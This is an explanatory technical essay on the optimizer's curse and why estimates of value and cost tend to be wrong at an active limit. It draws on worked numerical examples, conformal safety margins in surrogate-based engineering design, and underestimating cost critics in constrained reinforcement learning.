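# Errors in value estimates at the edge of permitted behaviour, and which forms of caution correct them

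## How choosing the best estimate produces error, and what a limit adds

When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than estimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. A limit on what is allowed adds a second problem. An engineer may want the cheapest pipe network that keeps water pressure above a minimum, or a company may want the most helpful chatbot that keeps harmful answers below some rate. The best choice is often right at the limit, so slightly overestimating the pressure or underestimating the rate of harmful answers is enough to break it.

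A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps each situation to an action, or each prompt to a response. Its reward is the quantity to maximise. Its cost is a quantity to keep low, such as harm, damage or money spent, and the cost limit is the highest cost allowed. Nobody can observe reward and cost in full before acting, so the optimiser (a person or program searching for high reward) works from estimates based on measurements, simulators or models fitted to data. In the examples below, a policy is one option from a short list.

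### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, with an example that Ben-Haim reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). Three options each have a true value of 0. An analyst's estimates of them contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst takes the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. The gap grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It averages 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

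In general, for estimates V of several options,

E[max V] ≥ max E[V], and for quantities to be minimised, E[min V] ≤ min E[V].

The average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest of the average estimates. The proof compares the winner, which is the option with the highest estimate, with the best option, which has the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as the best option's error. When estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

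The inequality for minima applies to a very common procedure, minimising the average cost over a sample of data. The lowest sample cost is on average below the lowest true cost, as *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) ties this bias to overfitting in machine learning. In finance it is also called "error maximization", as Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn mention in *From Data to Decisions* (2017).

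The size of the effect depends on how far apart the options' true values are. If they are −1, 0 and 1 instead of all 0, the analyst finds the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to a faulty simulation and published a correction, which showed that disappointment shrinks much more slowly as the true values move apart than they had first reported.

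Choosing the highest estimate adds no error when the only error is one that all the estimates share. For example, estimates for several ways of developing one oil field may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is there. If that guess is too high, every estimate is too high, but their ranking stays the same. Unequal noise makes the error from selection worse. *Goodness estimate biaser* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the case of ten plans with precise estimates and ten with noisy ones, where taking the highest estimate favours the noisy group.

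### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and not as the value itself. The analyst first writes down a prior, a probability distribution describing how good options of this kind usually are and how much they differ, and also states how noisy the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines the two into a revised estimate, the posterior mean, and the analyst ranks the options by that. When both distributions are normal,

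revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean, where α = s² / (s² + n²).

Here s is the standard deviation of true values across options, and n is the standard deviation of the noise. If s = n, α is one half and every estimate moves halfway toward the prior mean.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why this removes the average disappointment. The posterior mean is the average true value given all the estimates. Picking the option with the largest posterior mean uses no information beyond those estimates, so the winner's posterior mean is still correct on average. If all options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking and only lowers the winner's estimated value. If the noise is unequal, shrinkage can change the winner, because noisier estimates shrink further, and the resulting choice is on average at least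 as good.

The weakness of this correction is that it depends on the prior. In the three-option example the true values do not differ, so an analyst who knew this would set s to 0 and correctly revise every estimate to 0. An analyst who guessed s = 1 would cut the winning estimate from 0.85 to about 0.42, which is still 0.42 too high. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* observes that people who are unsure tend to write down priors that are too wide, and therefore shrink their estimates too little. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on charitable funding, goes further and argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic where uncertainty is large and poorly understood.

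This seems too pessimistic for settings with many similar past decisions. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a form of shrinkage on data from Meta and found less bias than with existing methods, even when the modelling assumptions failed substantially. They gave each experiment its own shrinkage factor because they think selection makes Bayesian answers especially sensitive to the prior.

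Other corrections need no prior. An analyst can choose an option with one set of estimates and value it with a second, independent set, but this requires splitting the data. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, instead derive estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid given that the option won.

### Five options and a limit

The next example gives each option a cost and sets a limit of 10 on that cost. Five options have true costs of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and each has a reward equal to its true cost. The optimiser has the exact rewards but only an unbiased estimate of each cost, with independent normal noise. It takes the highest-reward option whose estimated cost is at most 10. If it had the exact costs, it would take the option with a true cost of 10.

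Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The option at 12 passes the test only if its noise is −2 or lower, which happens 2.3% of the time. The option at 11 needs −1 or lower, which happens 15.9% of the time. The optimiser stays within the limit only when both fail the test, which has probability 0.977 × 0.841 = 0.822. It therefore breaks the limit about 18% of the time.

Doubling the noise halves the distances measured in standard deviations. The options at 12 and 11 now pass with probabilities of 15.9% and 30.9%. Both fail with probability 0.841 × 0.691 = 0.582, so the limit is broken about 42% of the time.

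With the noise back at 1, a safety margin of 1 means accepting only options with an estimated cost of 9 or less. The two forbidden options are then accepted only if their noise is −3 or lower and −2 or lower, respectively. Both are rejected with probability 0.999 × 0.977 = 0.976, so the limit is broken about 2% of the time.

| Option chosen (true cost and reward) | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Noise 1, margin 1 |
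|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 15.5% | 26.0% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 41.1% | 29.1% | 15.5% |
| 9 | 34.6% | 20.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 | 6.4% | 7.6% | 34.5% |
| No option passes | 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| Limit broken | 17.8% | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Average reward when an option passes | 9.73 | 10.23 | 8.85 |

The margin lowers the average reward from 9.73 to 8.85, and in 6.5% of cases it leaves no option to choose. Part of the lost reward came from choices that broke the limit. When only choices within the limit are counted, the average falls from 9.42 to 8.79. In the column for noise 2, the average reward is 10.23, which is higher than the 10 that the best permitted option offers, so anyone who tracked reward alone would conclude that worse cost estimates had improved the system.

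The cost estimate for each option is unbiased, but the estimates for options that pass the budget test are too low on average. With noise 1 and no margin, the chosen option has an average estimated cost of about 9.0 and a true cost of 9.7. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, describe this as an instance of the optimizer's curse, because a strategy is more likely to pass a budget test when the estimate happens to understate its cost.

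Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, points out that overvaluation arises whenever someone accepts an option because its estimate clears a threshold, even if no other options compete with it. When the option at 11 passes, its cost estimate is on average 1.53 too low. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the same figure for a proposed change to an AI system that is accepted although its true value is one standard deviation short of the threshold.

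A fixed margin protects only against the noise it was chosen for. When the noise is 2, a margin of 1 still allows the limit to be broken 21% of the time. Kim and Jang therefore consider a margin equal to some multiple of each option's estimated standard deviation, a form of what the literature on learning from data calls pessimism. But they note that the multiple does not correspond to any stated tolerance for breaking the limit, and that the value that works well varies from problem to problem.

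Bayesian shrinkage helps less reliably here than it did with the promised value, because it corrects the average error, whereas keeping to a limit depends on how often the true cost exceeds it. If the prior for the costs has mean 10 and variance 2, which matches the five options, and the noise is 1, every cost estimate moves a third of the way toward 10. None crosses 10, so the optimiser chooses exactly as before and breaks the limit just as often. A prior mean of 11 would act like a margin of 0.5. A prior mean of 9 would let through raw estimates of up to 10.5 and raise the rate of violations to 35%.

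### Three causes of error at a limit

The noise in this example represents sparse data. Measurements near a limit are often scarce because people who collect data have reason to stay away from the limit. If the analyst could average four independent measurements of each cost, the noise would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the optimiser would break the limit 2.3% of the time. The margin of 1 is equally safe, but its average reward is 8.85 instead of 9.52. Where it is practical to collect more data near the limit, doing so gives the same safety with less loss of reward.

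Selection by the optimiser is a separate cause of error. Suppose the list held ten options with a true cost of 11, each more rewarding than anything permitted. Each would still pass the test only 15.9% of the time, but at least one would pass 82% of the time. The estimates are as accurate as before, but the optimiser has more chances to find one that is too low. In practice selection and sparse data reinforce each other, since strong optimisation moves choices away from the regions where the estimates are reliable, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes. Measuring the chosen option again addresses selection directly. If the optimiser in the original example measured its choice once more, with new noise of 1, and dropped it when the second estimate exceeded 10, violations would fall to 2.5%. It would also end up with no option about 42% of the time, mostly because the option at exactly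 10 fails the second test half the time.

A wrong objective causes errors that would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose the recorded cost leaves out some harm worth 1.5 for every option, so that the option at 11 has a recorded cost of 9.5. With noise 1, the optimiser breaks the true limit 79% of the time. With perfect measurements it breaks the limit every time, because it always identifies the wrong option. Yudkowsky describes the corresponding problem for an AI system that has learned only part of what people value. Searching for the extreme of an incomplete objective tends to push whatever the objective omits to extreme values as well. More data is the right response when data are sparse, but it can make this problem worse, so it matters which of the two is causing the error.

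### Why a limit is unforgiving

An optimiser choosing by reward only has to rank the options correctly. If every reward estimate is too high by 5, the choice stays the same. Cost estimates are compared with a fixed limit, so their absolute values matter as well as their order.

Perfectly shared noise removes the optimizer's curse altogether when options are ranked by value, but it hardly helps at a limit. If all five cost estimates contain the same draw of noise, with a standard deviation of 1, the option at 11 still passes whenever that draw is −1 or lower. The optimiser therefore breaks the limit 15.9% of the time, compared with 17.8% when the noise is independent.

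Small mistakes about cost can also matter more than small mistakes about reward. Confusing two options with nearly equal rewards loses almost nothing, but mistaking a cost of 10.1 for one of 9.9 leads to a forbidden choice. *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021) studies rules that use experimental data to decide who should be eligible for a welfare programme when the cost of covering each person is uncertain. It proves that no such rule can, across all reasonable populations, both reliably stay within the budget and reliably match the best affordable benefit, even as the sample grows. Imposing the estimated budget as if it were the true one achieves neither. The option at exactly 10 illustrates the difficulty, because its estimated cost is above the limit half the time, however small the noise.

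Not every limit needs to be enforced this strictly. If overspending only means borrowing at a known price, a planner can weigh that price against the benefit. Sun worked out both kinds of rule for an expansion of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The rule designed to stay within the budget set eligibility below its current level. The rule that allowed overspending at a price extended eligibility to many more households, especially those with children. The difference between the two is roughly what was given up by enforcing the budget strictly in this case.

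All of this matters only when the limit is active, meaning that the chosen option meets it exactly and a looser limit would change the choice. If we reverse the rewards in the five-option example, so that the lowest-cost option has the highest reward, and keep the noise at 1, the optimiser breaks the limit about 0.03% of the time, because the highest reward is no longer near the limit. Active limits are common where reward and cost rise together. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, solved two engineering problems for many different objectives and found the learned limit active at 64% of the chosen designs in one problem and 70% in the other.

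## A learned safety constraint in engineering design

Engineers often have no formula for a constraint that a design must meet. For example, whether a water network keeps enough pressure at every junction depends on the flow through all of its pipes, which takes a simulator to calculate. Simulating every design an optimiser considers may take too long, so engineers simulate a sample of designs and fit a model to the results. The optimiser then uses this model, called a surrogate, as a fast approximation of the true constraint. The design it returns satisfies the surrogate but may violate the true constraint.

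Thind and colleagues found that the learned limit was active at most of the chosen designs in two problems. They also measured how often such designs broke the true limit, then tested whether these violations occurred because the designs lay close to the limit or because an optimiser had chosen them.

### A margin from held-out data

Suppose a design x is safe when h(x) ≤ 0, and let ĥ(x) be the surrogate's estimate of h(x). The surrogate's error is h(x) − ĥ(x). Where the error is positive, the surrogate is optimistic, and an unsafe design can appear safe, with ĥ(x) below zero and h(x) above it.

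Split conformal prediction is a standard way to choose a safety margin against such errors. The engineer simulates some random designs that were not used to fit the surrogate and sorts the surrogate's errors, h(x) − ĥ(x), from lowest to highest. With 99 designs and a target of 90%, the margin q̂ is the 90th error. The optimiser must then satisfy ĥ(x) + q̂ ≤ 0 instead of ĥ(x) ≤ 0. If the next design is another random draw from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. There is therefore a 90% probability that the margin "covers" the design, meaning that h(x) ≤ ĥ(x) + q̂. This guarantee holds however poor the surrogate is.

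In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) used a margin that widens where a second model predicts larger errors. They proved that the design returned by the optimiser then meets the true limit with at least the chosen probability, such as 90%, even though that design is not another random draw. In their experiments, which covered 100 optimisation problems in each of two applications, at least 90% of the returned designs met the limit.

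The proof by Ovalle and colleagues assumes that passing the padded constraint does not change the probability that the margin covers a design, either among designs that truly meet the limit or among those that break it. But an unsafe design can pass only when the margin fails to cover it. The assumption can therefore hold only if unsafe designs have no chance of passing, which is a stronger claim than the proof's conclusion.

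### Violations with and without the margin

Thind and colleagues used three test problems. The first is the methane reactor from the 2025 experiments, which turns methane into hydrogen and benzene. The second is the Williams–Otto plant, a chemical process with a recycle loop. The third is a model of the Hanoi water network. For each problem they solved 1,000 optimisations over five runs. Each optimisation had its own objective, which gave each design variable a weight.

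| Problem | What the designer chooses | Limit | Violation rate without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | Two gas flows, temperature, tube diameter, tube length | Benzene output of at least 50 | 0.488 | 0.485 |
| Williams–Otto plant | Reactor volume, temperature, two feeds, purge fraction | Product flow of at least 0.64 | 0.366 | 0.352 |
| Hanoi network | Diameters of eight groups of pipes | Pressure head of at least 30 m at every junction | 0.507 | 0.485 |

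The margin met the guarantee of split conformal prediction, covering between 88.9% and 94.0% of 800 random designs in every run. But it hardly changed the designs the optimiser returned, and in 6 of the 15 runs it led to slightly more violations than using no margin.

The effect was small partly because these surrogates already overestimated the true constraint at most of their training points. They covered most random designs without a margin, so the margin needed to cover 90% of them was small. In two runs it was slightly negative, which loosened the constraint. The violations therefore came from surrogates that were cautious almost everywhere except at the designs the optimiser chose.

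### Closeness to the limit or selection by the optimiser

Designs near a limit might be hard to predict however they are chosen. To check this, Thind and colleagues ran a separate experiment on the methane and Williams–Otto problems with two kinds of surrogate, a symbolic formula and a small neural network. They compared how often the margin covered random designs with how often it covered the designs returned for 100 objectives. Across 30 runs, the margin covered 89.5% to 99.0% of random designs. Its coverage of returned designs fell below 90% in 26 of those runs, to as low as 17%.

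That lowest figure came from the neural network on methane with the margin of Ovalle and colleagues, which is meant to be wider where errors are larger. Across five runs, this margin covered 17% to 46% of returned designs, while a constant margin on the same problem and type of surrogate covered 19% to 60%. The second model evidently failed to predict large errors at the designs that had them.

As a control, the researchers used random designs that were as close to the limit as the returned ones. They drew designs from the whole permitted range and kept those whose ĥ(x) plus the margin fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the values at the returned designs. In almost every run, the margin covered a larger share of these matched designs than of the returned ones, by 0.12 to 0.70. On Williams–Otto it covered at least 99% of the matched designs, a larger share than of random designs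 in general. Closeness to the limit therefore did not reduce coverage on Williams–Otto, and it accounted for only a small part of the lost coverage on methane.

One of the six combinations of problem, surrogate and margin gave little information. For methane with the symbolic formula and the variable margin, the returned designs lay in such a narrow band that three of the five runs produced no matched designs. Coverage of the returned designs was also mostly good there.

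It is harder to explain why being chosen by the solver causes the error. The solver may favour designs that the surrogate wrongly permits, or designs far from the training data, and a design can be both. In *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design aircraft wings, the surrogate's errors vary most away from the training data, and optimisation pushes designs into that same region. The matched designs do not separate these two effects, because they are spread along the whole limit, whereas solvers with linear objectives tend to return corners of the permitted region, where training data may be sparse.

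Where errors come from thin data, new simulations at the chosen designs should help. They did for electronic power modules in Yeh's *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026). Optimisers working from a surrogate fitted to 60 simulated designs ended up at the extremes of the permitted layer thicknesses, where the surrogate underestimated stress in the ceramic layer by up to 26%. Two rounds of new simulations cut the error to between 1% and 10%. The surrogate had predicted an improvement, but no design confirmed by simulation had lower ceramic stress than the best one already in the data. Yeh treats the stress figures as indicative only, because they depend on how finely the simulation divides up the material. Extreme designs are not always predicted badly, since predictions of warping at the confirmed designs were off by only 0.5% on average.

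Thind and colleagues also added a penalty that pulled the solver toward a fixed point well inside the safe region. As they raised its weight from 0 to 1,000, coverage of returned designs rose, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. This confirms that the solver's pursuit of the objective produced the errors. Because the penalty reduces both selection and closeness to the limit, this result can't separate their effects, and the matched designs are better evidence on that question.

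These results are hard to reconcile with the rate of at least 90% that Ovalle and colleagues reported. The objectives cannot explain the gap, since they were drawn in the same way here, but the surrogates and solvers differed. Coverage is also a stricter measure than safety when the constraint is inactive, because a design well inside the limit can be safe even if the margin fails to cover it.

### An example on the unit square

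Thind and colleagues prove that coverage of random designs puts no bound on the rate of violations at returned designs. In their example a design is a point (u, v) in a square with sides of length 1, and random designs are spread evenly over it. The true constraint and the surrogate are

h(u, v) = u + v − 1 and ĥ(u, v) = v − 1.

The surrogate leaves out u, so its error is exactly u. For 80% coverage the margin is about 0.8, because u is below 0.8 for 80% of random designs. The padded constraint ĥ + 0.8 ≤ 0 then permits every design with v ≤ 0.2.

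The solver minimises βu − v, where β differs between objectives. Increasing v lowers every objective, so the solver always raises v to 0.2. If β is positive, it also minimises u and returns (0, 0.2), where h = −0.8 and the design is safe. If β is negative, it returns (1, 0.2), where h = 0.2 and the design breaks the limit. The violation rate therefore equals the share of objectives with a negative β, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

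Raising the coverage to 99% makes the margin about 0.99 and lowers v to 0.01. The design at (1, 0.01) still breaks the limit, by 0.01 instead of 0.2. A stricter margin reduces the size of the violation but not its frequency. It also gives up more at the safe corner, where v could have been as high as 1.

More calibration data would only bring the margin closer to its target. The result does not depend on the surrogate being optimistic everywhere, because the best least-squares fit that uses v alone, v − 1/2, has errors that average zero and gives the same violation rate. The example shows only that this result is possible, since the share of objectives with a negative β could just as well be zero.

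### Why reweighting the calibration data fails

If returned designs differ from calibration designs, a natural remedy is to give more weight to the calibration designs that resemble the returned ones. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) worked this out for proteins in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. In the situation they call feedback covariate shift, a model trained on some data determines which new inputs people test, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Each data point's weight is a likelihood ratio, the probability density of its input under the design procedure divided by the density in the training data. The calculation also has to account for how different data would have changed the design procedure.

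In the protein experiments, the procedure chose designs at random. It favoured sequences with a high predicted score but gave every sequence some chance of being chosen, so the ratio was always defined. As a procedure moves further from the training data, the weight on the new design grows and the confidence set for its true score tends to widen.

When a solver stops at an active constraint, no weighting of the calibration data can represent its designs. They lie exactly on the surface where ĥ(x) + q̂ = 0, and a random design has zero probability of landing on that surface, just as a random point in a square has zero probability of falling on a given line. There is therefore no usable density ratio from which to compute the weights. Thind and colleagues prove this for errors with a continuous distribution, even when the constraint is active for only some of the objectives.

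Reweighting does work in *Conformal Policy Control*, where a new policy chooses actions at random with known probabilities. The method caps how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under a trusted older one, which keeps data from the older policy informative. An ordinary design solver returns a single point, without such probabilities.

### Testing the designs that the solver returns

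Thind and colleagues propose selected-risk calibration, which directly measures violations at returned designs. The selected risk is the probability that the design returned for a random objective breaks the true limit. The engineer first sets a target for this risk, which was 12% in the experiments, and an acceptable average loss in objective value compared with the plain conformal margin. The steps are as follows.

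1. Take five margin shapes, ranging from a constant margin to one proportional to the estimated local error. Scale each until its average cost on 100 objectives is within 1% of the acceptable cost, and drop any shape that cannot match it.
2. Solve 300 new objectives with each remaining shape, simulate the returned designs, and keep the shape with the fewest violations.
3. Fix that margin, solve another 300 new objectives, and count the violations. A failure to find any permitted design also counts as one.
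4. Certify the margin if there are at most 19 violations, and otherwise reject it.

The third step needs new objectives because the optimizer's curse applies to the winning shape's count in the second.

Nineteen violations in 300 is a rate of 6.3%, which is far below the 12% target to allow for chance. A margin with a true risk of 12% would average 36 violations, and the probability of seeing 19 or fewer is below 0.00125. The study tested 40 margins, so the probability that at least one passes with a selected risk above 12% is at most 40 × 0.00125 = 0.05.

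Of the 40 margins, 28 passed. The researchers tried 22 of these on 200 further objectives each, and the highest violation rate was 5%. Eight rejected margins had violation rates between 13% and 20% in the same check. The test is strict enough to reject some acceptable margins, but none of the rejected margins they checked was acceptable.

### Comparison at equal cost

Any method can reduce violations by giving up enough objective value, so a fair comparison holds that loss fixed. For this comparison, Thind and colleagues used a more flexible correction, fitted partly to errors at returned designs, and left out the certification step. The table gives violation rates when every method gives up as much objective value as the published margin of Ovalle and colleagues. Some averages in the full comparison are based on fewer than five runs.

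| Method | Methane | Williams–Otto | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to returned designs | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Margin of Ovalle and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| The same margin, refitted with the extra data | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Ensemble of five surrogates | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Locally weighted margin | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Larger constant margin | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
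| Higher conformal coverage level | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Across three budgets, the fitted correction had no more violations than the alternative in 57 of 62 comparisons. Much of its advantage on methane came from the 2,100 returned and near-limit designs in its data. Refitting the older margin with the same designs cut its violations from 33% to 12%. On Hanoi, the extra data made almost no difference to that margin.

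Hanoi is also where simpler methods matched or beat the fitted correction. At the largest budget, the ensemble, the locally weighted margin and the higher coverage level all had slightly fewer violations. Thind and colleagues suggest this is because the Hanoi surrogate was far more accurate. It explained over 99% of the variation in its training data, compared with 76% to 90% for the other two, which left little error for an elaborate correction to fix.

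Demanding a stricter margin is the simplest alternative, and its results depended on the surrogate. On methane, the researchers raised the conformal target from 90% to 99%. With the symbolic formula, the margin covered only 63% to 80% of returned designs at 98% and all of them at 99%, where objective values were 19.9% to 25.7% worse. An engineer relying on random designs could not have known that the step from 98% to 99% would make this difference. With the neural network, even the 99% margin covered only 76% to 96% of returned designs, and objective values were 3.3% to 11.8% worse.

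Confining the solver to the region spanned by the training designs was also expensive. On methane and Williams–Otto, even the cheapest version cost more than the largest budget in the table, and between 9 and 63 of every 200 returned designs still broke the limit. The surrogate was not accurate enough at the designs the solver chose, even though training data surrounded them.

### What the certificate costs and where it applies

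Certifying a margin at one cost level took 1,800 simulator runs: 1,500 to choose the shape and 300 for the final test. With a simulation as slow as Yeh's, which takes about 2.9 hours per design, that many runs would take seven months of continuous computing. An engineer who needs only a few designs would do better to simulate each one before using it. Certification makes sense when the same surrogate will be used for a great many objectives and there is no time to simulate each answer.

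The certificate also applies only to the solver and the distribution of objectives used in the test. Thind and colleagues drew objectives in equal numbers from five families, two of which they chose to steer the solver toward designs with large errors. This makes the test harder than one with purely random prices, but it may not represent any real application. An average violation rate of 12% could also come from a rate of 60% in one family and none in the other four.

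If later objectives come from a different distribution, the bound on the risk rises by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of objectives. A distance of 0.1 would raise the bound from 12% to 22%. On the unit square, a change in prices that made β negative for every objective would raise the violation rate to 100%, even if the surrogate and its margin stayed the same.

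## Cost estimates in safe reinforcement learning

An engineer usually fits a surrogate before the optimiser starts. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and the policy it is improving also determines which data it collects next. If the best policy lies at the cost limit, the program should eventually collect plenty of data about behaviour there. But its cost estimates still tend to be too low, and the policies it learns often break the limit.

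### A price on cost

The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the program observes a state s, such as a robot's position and its distance from nearby obstacles, and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward, a cost and a new state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the simulated tasks of Safety Gym, for example, a robot earns reward for approaching a goal and pays a cost for touching a hazard. The aim is to find the policy that solves

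maximise E[Q_r(s, a)] subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ d.

Q_r(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Q_c(s, a) is the expected total cost from the same point, and d is the cost limit. Both totals discount later rewards and costs, multiplying each by γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay.

The limit applies to the average cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for these methods, counts a policy as safe if its cost averages less than 25 over 128 test episodes (attempts at the task). A policy with a cost of 40 in half of its episodes and zero in the rest averages 20, so it would pass.

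The program cannot calculate Q_r and Q_c exactly, so it trains a critic for each, a neural network that predicts the total from the state and action. The Lagrangian method then puts a price on cost. The policy maximises

Q̂_r − λ(Q̂_c − d),

where the hats mark the critics' estimates and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. The program also keeps adjusting the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average Q̂_c − d)), where η is a small step size.

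The multiplier rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while the estimated cost is below it. If the estimates are right, the multiplier settles at a level that keeps the policy within the limit.

### How a cost critic becomes too low

Suppose two actions in some state both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimates contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. When the multiplier is high, the policy chooses mainly by estimated cost, so it takes the action with the lower estimate. That estimate averages 10 − 0.56 = 9.44, as in the optimizer's curse with two options. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trace the bias of cost critics to this choice of the lower estimate.

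The error then spreads, because critics learn from their own predictions. In temporal-difference learning, the program doesn't wait until the end of an episode to see the total cost. After moving from state s to state s′ at a cost of c, it adjusts its estimate for s toward

c + γ Q̂_c(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′. If the estimate for s′ is 0.56 too low, the target for s is too low by γ × 0.56. If s also offers two equally costly actions with fresh noise, choosing the lower estimate takes off another 0.56. With γ = 0.99, the estimate is 1.12 too low after two such choices and about 5.4 too low after ten.

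This example exaggerates the bias. Actions usually differ in true cost, which weakens the optimizer's curse, and a neural network's errors are not independent across states. The bias also depends on the multiplier λ. When λ is zero, the cost estimates don't affect the policy, so it has no tendency to pick actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

Many methods shift the policy slightly in whichever direction lowers the estimated cost, rather than comparing a list of actions. Gao and colleagues show that the cost of the new policy is still underestimated if the shift is small enough. Their result assumes that the critic does not, on average, overestimate the cost of the policy that exact costs would have produced.

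### Errors that move the multiplier the wrong way

Suppose the limit is 10, the policy's true cost is 10.3 and the critic's estimate is 9.8. The multiplier falls when it should rise. The policy then gives more weight to reward and moves further over the limit. The opposite error, an estimate of 10.2 for a policy whose true cost is 9.7, raises the multiplier when the policy is already within the limit. In both cases the critic may rank every action correctly, which would be enough to maximise reward but not to enforce a cost limit.

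A constant error in the cost estimate shifts the point at which training settles. If the cost limit is 10 and the critic's estimate is always 2 too low, the multiplier stops changing when the estimated cost is 10 and the true cost is 12.

Discounting makes the margin for error smaller than it looks. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, converted the limit for an episode of T steps into a limit for the critic with the formula

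d = episode limit × (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ)).

The navigation tasks have 400 steps, γ = 0.975 and a cost limit of 10 per episode, which gives a discounted limit of about 1. If costs are spread evenly over the episode, an error of 0.2 in the critic corresponds to 2 units of cost per episode.

One remedy is to update the multiplier without using the critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) uses the actual cost of each training episode instead, because critic bias was large enough to prevent the program from learning safe policies. The policy still depends on the critic's estimates of which actions are costly.

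*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) instead measures the gap between the critic's average estimate and the average cost of recent episodes, and subtracts it when searching for safer actions. The paper calls this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and lengths of time. A single correction also cannot fix errors that differ between actions.

### Overestimated rewards and twin critics

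Reward estimates tend to be too high for the same reason, as Thrun and Schwartz described in 1993. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) trains two sets of estimates on separate data, then uses one to choose an action and the other to value it.

The two sets of value estimates need to have different errors. In methods that train a separate policy network, the policy changes slowly and the two sets stay close together, so some of the bias remains. TD3, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two critics and uses the lower of their reward estimates.

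For costs, the equivalent is to use the higher estimate. Gao and colleagues tried this on two navigation tasks and found that it reduced underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to remaining correlation between the two networks. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four cost estimates to decide whether an action is safe enough to take, and presents this as a heuristic that makes underestimation less likely.

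### Comparing critics with measured costs

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm. SAC-Lag is off-policy, meaning it reuses data from earlier versions of the policy. To approximate the true value during training on two tasks, they averaged the discounted costs over 100 episodes of the current policy. The critic's estimates were far too low, and the policies did poorly at staying within the cost limit.

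Gao and colleagues found the same bias in two on-policy methods, which collect fresh data with each new policy. This suggests that the bias does not come only from using earlier policies' data to judge the current one. One method was CPO, which restricts how far each update can move the policy. The other was PID Lagrangian, whose multiplier responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and how fast cost is rising. The researchers averaged 1,000 episodes to approximate the true value, and found that both critics' estimates were consistently too low across several environments.

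Neither study used a control, like the matched designs of Thind and colleagues, to compare the critic's errors on chosen actions with its errors on similar actions the policy did not choose. The measurements therefore show that the critics' cost estimates were too low for the policies in use, but not how much of the error came from selection. Some of the error may have arisen because the critics learned rare costs badly.

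### A margin from disagreement between critics

Wu and colleagues replaced the single cost critic with an ensemble, several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The policy and the multiplier both use an upper confidence bound:

cautious estimate = mean + k × standard deviation of the critics' estimates.

Suppose the limit is 10 and four critics estimate a policy's cost at 8, 9, 11 and 12. Their mean is 10, so the ordinary method would leave the multiplier unchanged. Their standard deviation is 1.58, so the cautious estimate is 10.8 with k = 0.5 and 13.2 with k = 2, and the multiplier rises in both cases. If the disagreement stayed the same, the mean would have to fall to 9.2 or 6.8, respectively, for the cautious estimate to meet the limit.

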